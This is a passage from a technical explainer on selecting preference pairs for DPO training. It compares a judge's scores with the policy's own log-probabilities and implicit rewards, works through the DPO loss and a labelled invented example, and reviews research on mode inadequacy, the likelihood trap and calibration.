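# Selecting Preference Pairs by a Judge's Scores and the Model's Own Log-Probability

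## How preference pairs are built and what the two scores measure

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between answers. Each preference pair holds two answers to the same prompt, a better one (the chosen answer) and a worse one (the rejected answer), and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial, general training on text. The other two are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

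The answers in a preference pair often come from the model being trained, which researchers call the policy because it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy writes several answers, and developers usually pick two of them using scores from a judge, meaning any evaluator outside the policy. They can also use the probability that the policy assigns to each answer, which takes little extra compute to obtain. The judge's score and the policy's probability measure different things and often rank the same answers differently. Some researchers ignore the policy's probability when they build pairs, some look for pairs on which the two rankings conflict, some drop those pairs, and some prefer pairs whose judge scores are far apart but whose policy probabilities are close.

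### From prompt to pair

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe for building preference pairs. LLM-jp, a Japanese organisation that trains open models, took a model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and had it write four candidate answers to each prompt. A different language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, served as judge and gave each candidate a whole-number score for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer.

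LLM-jp then kept a pair only if the best score was above 6 and the judge margin (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) was at least 2. To guard against length bias, it also removed pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the other. Safety prompts went through the same steps, with a scale of 1 to 5 and a minimum judge margin of 1. None of these steps used the policy's own probabilities.

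Other teams mostly keep this procedure but change the number of answers they sample. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) samples five answers per prompt and scores them with PairRM, a small reward model. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) also pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and cites earlier work in which five samples were enough for large gains. In machine translation, *CRPO* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 64 candidate translations for each source sentence. Instead of taking only the extremes, one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings and used all six possible pairs from each set. With 64 candidates there are 2,016 possible pairs, so a developer who does not want to train on all of them has many to choose from.

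Preference pairs are on-policy data when their answers come from the model being trained. Using a ready-made dataset of answers from other models or from people avoids having to sample new ones, but the dataset may contain text that the model would hardly ever generate.

The judge can be a reward model, a language model with written grading instructions, an automatic quality metric, or a check against a known answer. *Q-Reflector* (2026) checks against a known answer. Its model looks at screenshots from before and after an action on a computer and gives a verdict, and each pair consists of one answer with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. A prompt yields no pair if all five sampled answers are right or all five are wrong. The paper acknowledges that a right verdict can come with a wrong explanation, and the explanations were not scored. Any judge's score covers only what that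 judge checks, and each judge has its own scale, so a margin of 2 from one judge can't be compared directly with a margin of 2 from another.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

A reward model is a language model rebuilt to return a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual construction: developers copy a language model, put a layer with one output at its end, and train it on people's choices between answers. People's choices come as wins and losses, while the reward model has to produce numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. That rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results:

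$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y₁* and *y₂* are two answers to it, and *r(x, y)* is the reward, a number representing the quality of answer *y*. The left side is the probability that a person prefers *y₁* to *y₂*. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each answer is preferred half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

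The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that this approach keeps four models in memory at once and is difficult to tune. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs two models and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective as the older method, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. A constant β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

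This goal has an exact solution. The best policy, π\*, takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

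$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here ρ\*(*y*) is a ratio: the probability that the best policy gives to answer *y*, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the policy under training in the place of the ideal one turns the ratio into ρ_θ(*y*), the policy's probability for answer *y* divided by the reference model's, and gives the DPO loss for a single pair:

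$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The chosen answer is *y_w* (for "win"), the rejected answer is *y_l* (for "lose"), and θ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default, and LLM-jp used 0.5.

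The judge's scores determine which answer is *y_w* and which is *y_l*, but they do not appear in the loss formula. A pair whose scores differ by 9 points therefore produces the same loss as a pair whose scores differ by 2, if the probabilities are the same. Under standard DPO, the size of the judge's margin can affect training only through the selection of pairs.

The policy's probabilities, by contrast, remain in the loss throughout training. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The strength of the push is β times σ of the rejected answer's lead, which is the second β-term in the loss minus the first. The push is therefore stronger for pairs the policy currently has in the wrong order than for pairs already well in the right order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model degenerated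 into repeating single words on harder tasks such as summarisation.

### Three measures of the model's own signal

Papers measure a model's "confidence" or "own preference" in one of three ways, and these can rank the same two answers differently.

The most direct is the sequence log-probability. A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

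$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here *y_i* is the *i*-th token, *y_<i* is all the tokens before it, and |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. *Q-Reflector* specifies that the sum includes every token of the answer, from the first to the end-of-text marker, and none of the prompt. Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so the sum is never above zero, and long answers tend to have lower sums than short ones. Values closer to zero mean a more probable answer. Standard DPO uses these sums, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* states that its training did not divide them by length. Cui and colleagues measure confidence as the difference between two sequence log-probabilities under the reference model.

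Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the per-token log-probability:

$$\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Meng and colleagues built their training method, SimPO, on the average log-probability per token. They argued that this average is closer to what guides a model when it generates text, and that the plain sum pushes a model to inflate the probability of long answers. Confusingly, they also call the average, multiplied by a constant, an "implicit reward", a term that already referred to a different quantity.

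The implicit reward in the original sense comes from the DPO derivation. It is the β-term that appears twice in the loss:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\text{policy's probability of } y}{\text{reference model's probability of } y}$$

The implicit reward measures how much preference training has changed an answer's probability relative to the reference model. It is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less probable. It does not measure how probable the answer was to begin with, so a rare answer can have a high implicit reward while a very common one has a reward of zero. Meng and colleagues checked how often ranking by implicit reward agrees with ranking by per-token log-probability in models trained with DPO. The chosen answer had the higher per-token log-probability in only about half of the training pairs, which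 is what chance would give.

Before the first step of preference training, the policy and the reference model are the same model. The ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every answer, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero. The DPO loss is then log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. Cui and colleagues wanted to select pairs by their loss, so they used a related loss that leaves out the reference model. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, reach the same conclusion by estimating how much one DPO step on a given pair improves the average judge score. They find that at the start of training the estimate depends on the pair only through the judge margin. Unlike the zero implicit reward, which follows from the definition, this estimate rests on simplifying assumptions about the model's gradients.

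An implicit reward therefore requires a model that has already had some preference training, together with the reference model it started from. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states this requirement explicitly, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) meets it by using a model that has completed a DPO run. A trial run takes less compute. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a small model on a small random sample of the pairs and compare its probabilities before and after. A small model is enough because the implicit rewards of different models are similar. On the public dataset UltraFeedback, the margins from a one-billion-parameter model correlated strongly with those from a three-billion-parameter model.

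The implicit reward depends on the labels used in the trial run. If those labels come from the same judge that later scores the candidates, the two signals are not independent, and some of their agreement arises because both reflect that judge's preferences. Log-probabilities from a model not trained on the judge's labels avoid this problem.

### Four candidates and four cases

The table below is an invented example. It compares four candidate answers to the same prompt. Each is 30 tokens long, so length does not affect the comparison. The judge scores them between 0 and 1. The log-probabilities come from the policy before preference training, and the implicit rewards come from a copy of that policy after a short trial run.

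| Candidate | Judge score | Sequence log-probability | Per-token log-probability | Implicit reward after trial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −42 | −1.4 | −1 |
| B | 0.80 | −24 | −0.8 | +1 |
| C | 0.45 | −18 | −0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | −60 | −2.0 | −2 |

The judge ranks the candidates A, B, C, D. The sequence log-probability ranks them C, B, A, D, and the implicit reward ranks them B, C, A, D. Before the trial run, all four implicit rewards in the last column would have been zero. If β was 0.5, B's implicit reward of +1 means the trial run raised B's sequence log-probability by 2, from −24 to −22, making the answer about seven times as probable.

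Four candidates make six pairs. For each pair, the next table gives the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, both on the judge's scores (the judge margin) and on one of the model's own measures (the model margin).

| Chosen and rejected | Judge margin | Model margin, sequence log-probability | Model margin, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | −18 | −2 |
| A and C | 0.45 | −24 | −1 |
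| A and D | 0.70 | +18 | +1 |
| B and C | 0.35 | −6 | +1 |
| B and D | 0.60 | +36 | +3 |
| C and D | 0.25 | +42 | +2 |

When the model margin is negative, the judge and the model rank the two answers in opposite order, and the pair is called a disagreement pair. The clearest case is A and C, where the judge scores A well above C, but the policy is e²⁴, or roughly 26 billion, times as likely to write exactly C as exactly A. Ratios this large are normal for whole answers. The gap per token is modest, with a typical token probability of 0.55 for C and 0.25 for A. B and C are a disagreement pair by sequence log-probability but an agreement pair by implicit reward, so it is necessary to name the measure every time.

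Such disagreement is common in real data. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the judge margins and implicit-reward margins of UltraFeedback pairs. Pairs with a large positive implicit-reward margin had judge margins of all sizes, including strongly negative ones.

Each candidate in the example has one of four combinations of judge score and model probability. "High" and "low" can only be relative to the other candidates for the same prompt. Any particular 30-token answer is extremely improbable in absolute terms, and the policy produced all four.

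B has a high judge score and a high probability, which suggests that the policy already does this well and that training on B as the chosen answer mostly reinforces what it already does. D is low on both. It is a poor answer that the policy rarely gives, and it is safe to use as the rejected answer, but the policy may not learn much from it. Jin and colleagues warn that using the least likely candidate as the rejected answer often yields pairs that are trivially easy to tell apart.

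The other two combinations are harder to interpret. C, with a low judge score and a high probability, may be a mistake the policy makes habitually because similar text was frequent in its training data, in which case training against it would help a lot. But C may also be a correct, ordinary answer that the judge scores too low. A, with a high judge score and a low probability, may be a better answer than the policy usually produces, which is how Cui and colleagues see such cases. It may equally be a flawed answer with some feature that the judge overrates.

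*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a judge's error. In a pair from the data used for SimPO, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The combined gap of 11.7 is nearly seven times the dataset average, so a rule that selects pairs with the widest gap between judge and model would have ranked this mislabelled pair near the top. The scores alone could not have revealed the error, because a pair in which the judge is right and the model is wrong can have the same scores.

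## Why a model's most probable answers can score badly

Candidate C in the invented example had the highest log-probability of the four but a poor judge score. Machine translation researchers noticed this pattern years before DPO existed, and much of the evidence comes from their field.

Initial training and supervised fine-tuning both use maximum likelihood, which adjusts a language model to make its training text as probable as possible. A model that fits its data well gives each text a probability close to how often people would write it. The training objective does not include quality. If people answer a question with a stock phrase ten times as often as with one particular careful explanation, a well-fitted model should make the stock phrase about ten times as probable.

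A model can also spread its probability over so many good answers that each is less probable than a single bad one. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to good answers, spread evenly over 1,000 phrasings, and 1% to "I don't know." Each good phrasing then has a probability of 0.09%, so "I don't know" is about eleven times as probable as any of them, even though nine out of ten random samples would be good. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) gives a real example of correct answers being spread out. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, answered a maths problem about the rows of a marching band 100 times and got it right 22 times. When the researchers sorted the answers into ten clusters by meaning, nine contained at least one correct answer.

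Sequence log-probability also favours short and truncated answers. Dividing it by the number of tokens can introduce the opposite bias, towards long answers, because later tokens are easier to predict. In the same Qwen samples, the average log-probability of a token rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth.

Finally, a model can learn errors from its data. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) cites a 2018 finding by Ott and colleagues that models gave too much probability to copying the source sentence when some of the "translations" in their training data were just copies. A sentence can be copied in only one way, but its correct translations have many possible wordings that share the probability, so even an uncommon error like copying can be more probable than any single correct answer.

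### Empty translations and the inadequacy of the mode

A model's most probable output is called its mode. For years, translation systems tried to output the mode but could only approximate it, because there are too many possible translations to check. The usual approximation, beam search, builds translations from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step.

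In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences. Every added token lowers the log-probability, so the search could abandon a partial translation as soon as it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, was 30.3 for beam search with a beam of ten and 2.1 for exact search. Beam search produced usable output because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

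The problem was worst for sentences above 40 tokens, where the mode was almost always empty. A larger model did better, but its mode was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences. Dividing the log-probability by length brought translations back to a normal length, but on the subset of sentences where the researchers tried this, exact search still scored slightly lower than ordinary beam search (36.4 versus 37.0 BLEU).

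Eikema and Aziz argued that such results are evidence against searching for the mode more than against the model or maximum-likelihood training. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. For sentences similar to the training data, these samples covered 16% to 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala test sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1%. The empty translation appeared among the samples for 3% to 33% of test sentences, and then only about once. The most probable output can therefore have a probability of only around 0.1%. Eikema and Aziz call the mode's failure to represent good translations the inadequacy of the mode.

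The empty-translation result is less alarming for preference training because developers normally sample candidates at random instead of searching for the most probable answer, and a handful of samples will rarely include an extreme failure like an empty string. Random samples also include good translations. Eikema and Aziz used METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, to pick the best of 30 samples for each test sentence. The selected translations averaged 32.0, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single random sample. The selection relied on the human translations, so the 32.0 shows what a very good judge could achieve, not what the model's own probabilities would.

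### The likelihood trap and the probability-quality paradox

Translation has a fairly narrow range of acceptable outputs. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied open-ended text in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations of short prompts, chosen to span a wide range of log-probabilities, on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with sequence log-probability up to about −58, then fell at higher log-probabilities. They call this decline the likelihood trap.

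In one example, the prompt was about a company that had changed its phone menu. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt. Repetition is highly probable because a model can predict text it has just seen. Random sampling rarely led to this problem, as less than 0.5% of samples had log-probabilities above the turning point of −58. That value applies to one model and one length of text, so it can't serve as a general threshold.

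Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offered an explanation for the turning point. In information theory, the negative log-probability of a text measures how much information it carries. Very predictable text is dull, and very unpredictable text is hard to follow. They therefore proposed that good text should carry about as much information as the model's random samples do on average. This average is the model's entropy:

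$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

To test the idea, they generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, both early language models, using several decoding methods (ways of turning a model's probabilities into text). Human raters scored more than 3,000 texts. Highly rated stories had information content clustered around the entropy, while poorly rated ones skewed towards much lower information content, meaning higher probability. Dividing information content by length did not change the pattern. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range.

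If Meister and colleagues are right, higher probability is the wrong criterion for choosing among candidates, because a candidate with a log-probability far above or below the average would be suspect. But their raters compared texts from different decoding methods, including beam search, which is designed to find probable text. Random samples from one model differ much less, so the paradox may be weaker among them.

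### Several answers to the same prompt

To select pairs, we need to know whether the more probable answers to a given prompt are better. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured this on much newer models. They sampled 32 answers per prompt on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. For each prompt, they computed the rank correlation between an answer's sequence log-probability and whether it was correct.

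For the Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the correlations were spread symmetrically around zero. More probable answers were more often correct on some prompts and less often correct on others. The exception was MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the average correlation was positive. This held both for base models, which have had only their initial training, and for versions with further training.

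A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take a majority vote. Giving more probable answers more weight in the vote often did worse than counting all answers equally, as expected if probability is only weakly related to correctness among answers to the same prompt.

The near-zero correlation is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Zenn and Geiping sampled at a low temperature, which concentrates sampling on probable tokens, so their 32 answers probably differed less in log-probability than typical candidates for preference pairs. They also found correlations centred near zero when they compared answers from eight different decoding methods, but with only eight answers per prompt. Second, and more importantly, they measured correctness, whereas many judges score helpfulness or style and can give two correct answers very different scores. Deng and colleagues found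 a weak correlation between judge margins and implicit-reward margins, which suggests that log-probability is only loosely related to judged quality as well, although implicit reward is a different measure.

### Training probability to follow quality

If probability does not track quality by itself, one option is to train the model until it does. Sequence-likelihood calibration, or SLiC, takes this approach. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the main part of the loss in a version known as SLiC-HF:

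$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\Big(0,\; \gamma - \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The hinge term pushes the chosen answer's log-probability above the rejected answer's, and is zero once the gap is at least γ. Unlike DPO's loss, it compares the two probabilities directly, so it can't reach zero while the rejected answer is more probable. A second term discourages the chosen answer's probability from falling below its value under the reference model.

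Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, used whole groups of answers in place of pairs. They took a set of translations of each source sentence, 16 in their main set-up, and scored them with an automatic quality metric. Training then maximized the correlation between the scores and the model's log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

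Here *z_i* is the log-probability of translation *i*, *q_i* is its quality score, *k* is the number of translations, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within the group. Unlike standard DPO, this loss depends on the size of the judge's margins. A further term trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring translation.

About 2,000 source sentences per language were enough for this training. On English-to-German translation, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 94.2 on the metric XCOMET, compared with 92.2 after training with CPO, a pairwise preference method. Its average log-probability per token also agreed with expert human ratings about as well as some specialised quality-estimation models did. Training can therefore raise the low correlation between probability and quality. But the model has learned its ranking from the judge, so using its log-probability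 to check the same judge's scores would be partly circular.

Raising the probability of chosen answers doesn't reliably make a model better, either. Shi and colleagues trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with the hinge loss, DPO, and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. They tried six settings of each method and tracked the log-probability of chosen answers in held-out data. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's outputs with GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 433 prompts.

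Performance peaked at intermediate log-probabilities, and a curve with a single bend fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line. The models with the widest gaps between chosen and rejected answers were not the best, and for DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with declining performance after about 1,000 training steps. Shi and colleagues call this likelihood over-optimisation. They attribute it mainly to lost diversity, since models that gave chosen answers somewhat lower probability produced more varied text. The results suggest that a wide model margin is a poor sign of successful training, but they come from comparing trained models, so they don't show which of two candidates a developer should choose.

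### Confidence after several rounds of training

Many developers repeat preference training, sampling new candidates from the updated policy each time, so the policy's probabilities reflect the earlier rounds. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that maximum-likelihood training teaches a model realistic probabilities, while DPO and reinforcement learning push it towards overconfidence. DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of two answers, whether or not those probabilities match how often the model is right.

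To test this, they further trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They measured confidence as the probability of a class label or, for longer answers, the probability that the model would reply "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The results below are averages over seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
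|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

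The table only partly supports the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Both did much worse than supervised fine-tuning, but compared with the starting model, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and only DPO lowered it. Both reduced calibration error, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The clearest damage was on school maths problems, where DPO reduced AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629 while accuracy rose slightly. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much harm that earlier training did.

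In another test, they let the model look up information whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the rate from 2% to 84%. A selection rule with a fixed cut-off does little to separate moderately confident answers from very confident ones when a model's confidence values are as extreme as the starting model's.

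These measures of confidence are not sequence log-probabilities, and the experiment covers one additional round of training. But the formula for the best policy in the DPO derivation gives some idea of what several rounds would do to log-probabilities. Suppose that each round reaches its ideal solution, uses the same rewards *r*, and takes the previous round's policy as its new reference model. After *k* rounds,

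$$\log \pi_k(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{k}{\beta}\,r(x,y) + c_k(x)$$

where π₀ is the policy before any preference training and the last term is the same for all answers to a prompt. The model margin therefore grows by the judge margin divided by β in every round. Take candidates A and C from the earlier example, with a judge margin of 0.45 and a model margin of −24 on sequence log-probability. If the judge's scores serve as rewards and β is 0.1, each round adds 4.5. After six rounds the model margin is +3, and the disagreement has gone.

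It would have gone whether or not the judge was right about A and C. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so the change would be slower and less regular, but the direction should be the same. A selection method that treats the policy's agreement with the judge as independent support is better justified in the first round than in the fifth. To avoid this problem, developers could compute log-probabilities with the original model throughout, but those values wouldn't describe the current policy. Developers who need the current policy's confidence could check it against a small set of questions with known answers after each round, and reset any cut-offs accordingly.

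### Where probability does track correctness

A model's probability for an answer predicts correctness much better across different prompts than among answers to the same prompt. When Zenn and Geiping pooled answers to all the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more often correct, especially for models trained beyond the initial stage. This is probably because easy questions get answers that are both probable and correct. Probability therefore helps a developer identify prompts the model already handles well, but it helps much less in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

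Within a prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness tended to be more positive when more of the 32 answers were correct, though it varied widely. One possible explanation is that a model that usually gets a question right has concentrated its probability on correct answers, while the most probable answer to a question it usually gets wrong may be the mistake it makes most often. Probability is therefore safest to use on prompts the model already answers well, which are also where it needs the least help.

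In almost every setting, a very low probability is a useful warning that an answer may be bad. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* reports a test on 1,500 maths and reasoning problems, with 100 answers from Qwen-2.5-3B to each. The researchers labelled an answer correct if its log-probability exceeded a threshold, and measured how accurate these labels were. Judging by their size, the thresholds are per-token averages. Accuracy improved as the threshold rose to −2.5, stayed level up to −1.0, and then fell because the rule rejected too many correct answers. Any threshold will do this if it is strict enough, so the fall is not evidence of a likelihood trap. But the improvement up to −2.5 shows that extremely improbable answers were mostly wrong. At its best, the rule was about as accurate as language-model judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which reached 74% and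 77%. A judge with 70 billion parameters reached 82%.

Higher probability also goes with better factual recall. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the models that gave chosen answers higher probability did better on two sets of factual questions, even where their open-ended writing was worse. A factual question has few acceptable answers, so probability isn't split among thousands of good phrasings.

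When selecting pairs, a developer can reasonably use log-probability to flag candidates that are far less probable than the rest, and give it more weight on mathematics or factual questions that the model often gets right. On open-ended prompts, log-probability is better treated as a measure of what the model tends to write. That can still matter for choosing pairs, since training has more to change when the model's typical answers differ from those the judge scores highly.

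## The case for selecting by the judge alone

If log-probability barely predicts which of two answers is better, a developer can leave it out and choose pairs by the judge's scores alone, as many published recipes do. This is simpler, and there are theoretical reasons to think that the policy's probabilities add nothing when the policy itself generated the candidates.

### Sampling already reflects probability

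When the policy writes the candidates, they already reflect how probable each kind of answer is. If the policy makes a particular mistake in 30% of its answers, a set of five candidates has an 83% chance of containing that mistake at least once. For a mistake it makes in 1% of its answers, the chance is only 5%. As long as the judge marks both mistakes down, training corrects the common one far more often. A rule that also favoured probable answers would count their probability twice.

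*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) puts this in mathematical terms. If the policy draws two answers at random, the chance of getting a given pair is proportional to the product of the two answers' probabilities. Pairs in a ready-made dataset don't occur at these frequencies, so WPO multiplies the loss on each pair by its answers' probabilities, measured per token, to make the data resemble on-policy data. Answers that the policy wrote itself should all have a weight of 1. Raw per-token probabilities didn't achieve this because a model is more confident on some prompts than on others, so WPO corrects for that difference.

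*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a clearer version of the argument. The proper weight for an answer is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. When the two policies are the same, this ratio is 1 for every answer, so no correction is needed.

In practice the match is only approximate, because developers often sample in a way that leaves out improbable tokens and the policy changes during training. Zhou and colleagues' results also fit the theory only partly. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weighting raised the win rate by 5.6 points on data from other models and, as expected, by less (1.6 points) on a mixture that included the policy's own answers.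 But for Mistral-7B the gain was about 4 points in both cases.

### The reference model's probability cancels

A second argument comes from the formula for the ideal policy in the DPO derivation. Take its logarithm for the chosen answer and for the rejected one, and subtract. *Z(x)* drops out, and moving the reference model's log-probabilities to the left-hand side gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \;=\; \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

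The left-hand side is the gap between the two log-probabilities after training minus the gap before it. If the judge's scores serve as rewards, the right-hand side is the judge margin divided by β. The change in the gap therefore does not depend on how probable the two answers were before training.

Here are the six pairs from the invented example, with β set to 0.1:

| Chosen and rejected | Gap before training | Change | Gap after training |
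|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | +18 | +7.0 | +25.0 |
| B and D | +36 | +6.0 | +42.0 |
| A and C | −24 | +4.5 | −19.5 |
| B and C | −6 | +3.5 | −2.5 |
| C and D | +42 | +2.5 | +44.5 |
| A and B | −18 | +1.0 | −17.0 |

A and D move furthest apart, although the policy already ranked them correctly. A developer who wants the pairs that change most should therefore sort by judge margin and ignore the second column. This result describes the ideal end of training, and Jin and colleagues' estimate for the first step also depended on the judge margin alone.

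Cui and colleagues, who favour a combined rule, first derive the same result. They then replace the ideal policy with a target that follows the judge's scores and leaves out the reference model, on the grounds that translation quality is what matters in use. With this target, the reference model's probabilities no longer cancel. The choice between the two targets depends partly on the goal. The ideal policy in the DPO derivation still prefers C to A after training, because it is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the cancellation argument.

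The argument also has a technical weakness. The DPO loss depends on the judge only through the label for which answer won. If the higher-scoring answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and nothing stops the gap at the judge margin divided by β. More importantly, the formula predicts how much a pair's probabilities will change, not how much the model will improve.

### Two unlike scales

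Any rule that adds a judge margin to a log-probability margin must weight one against the other. In the example, judge margins run from 0.10 to 0.70, while sequence log-probability margins run from −24 to +42. Suppose a rule multiplies the judge margin by *K* and adds the rejected answer's log-probability minus the chosen answer's. With A as the chosen answer, the rule picks C as the rejected answer if *K* is below 168, and D if it is above. If every answer were twice as long and its log-probability twice as negative, the threshold would be 336.

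Cui and colleagues acknowledge that *K* needs careful tuning, because it has to both convert between the two scales and set how far to trust the judge. Their second version multiplies the two margins and so doesn't need *K*, which weakens the objection about tuning. Judge-only rules also have settings, but a cut-off on a single scale is easier to understand and to check by reading a few pairs near it.

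### Three ways to use the scores

The simplest judge-only rule is best-against-worst selection, which pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest. In the example, it picks A and D, with a judge margin of 0.70. It yields one pair per prompt and discards the other candidates.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, keep every pair with a wide enough margin. They sample 16 answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and go through all 120 possible pairs. A pair of answers *i* and *j* enters the training set if

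$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

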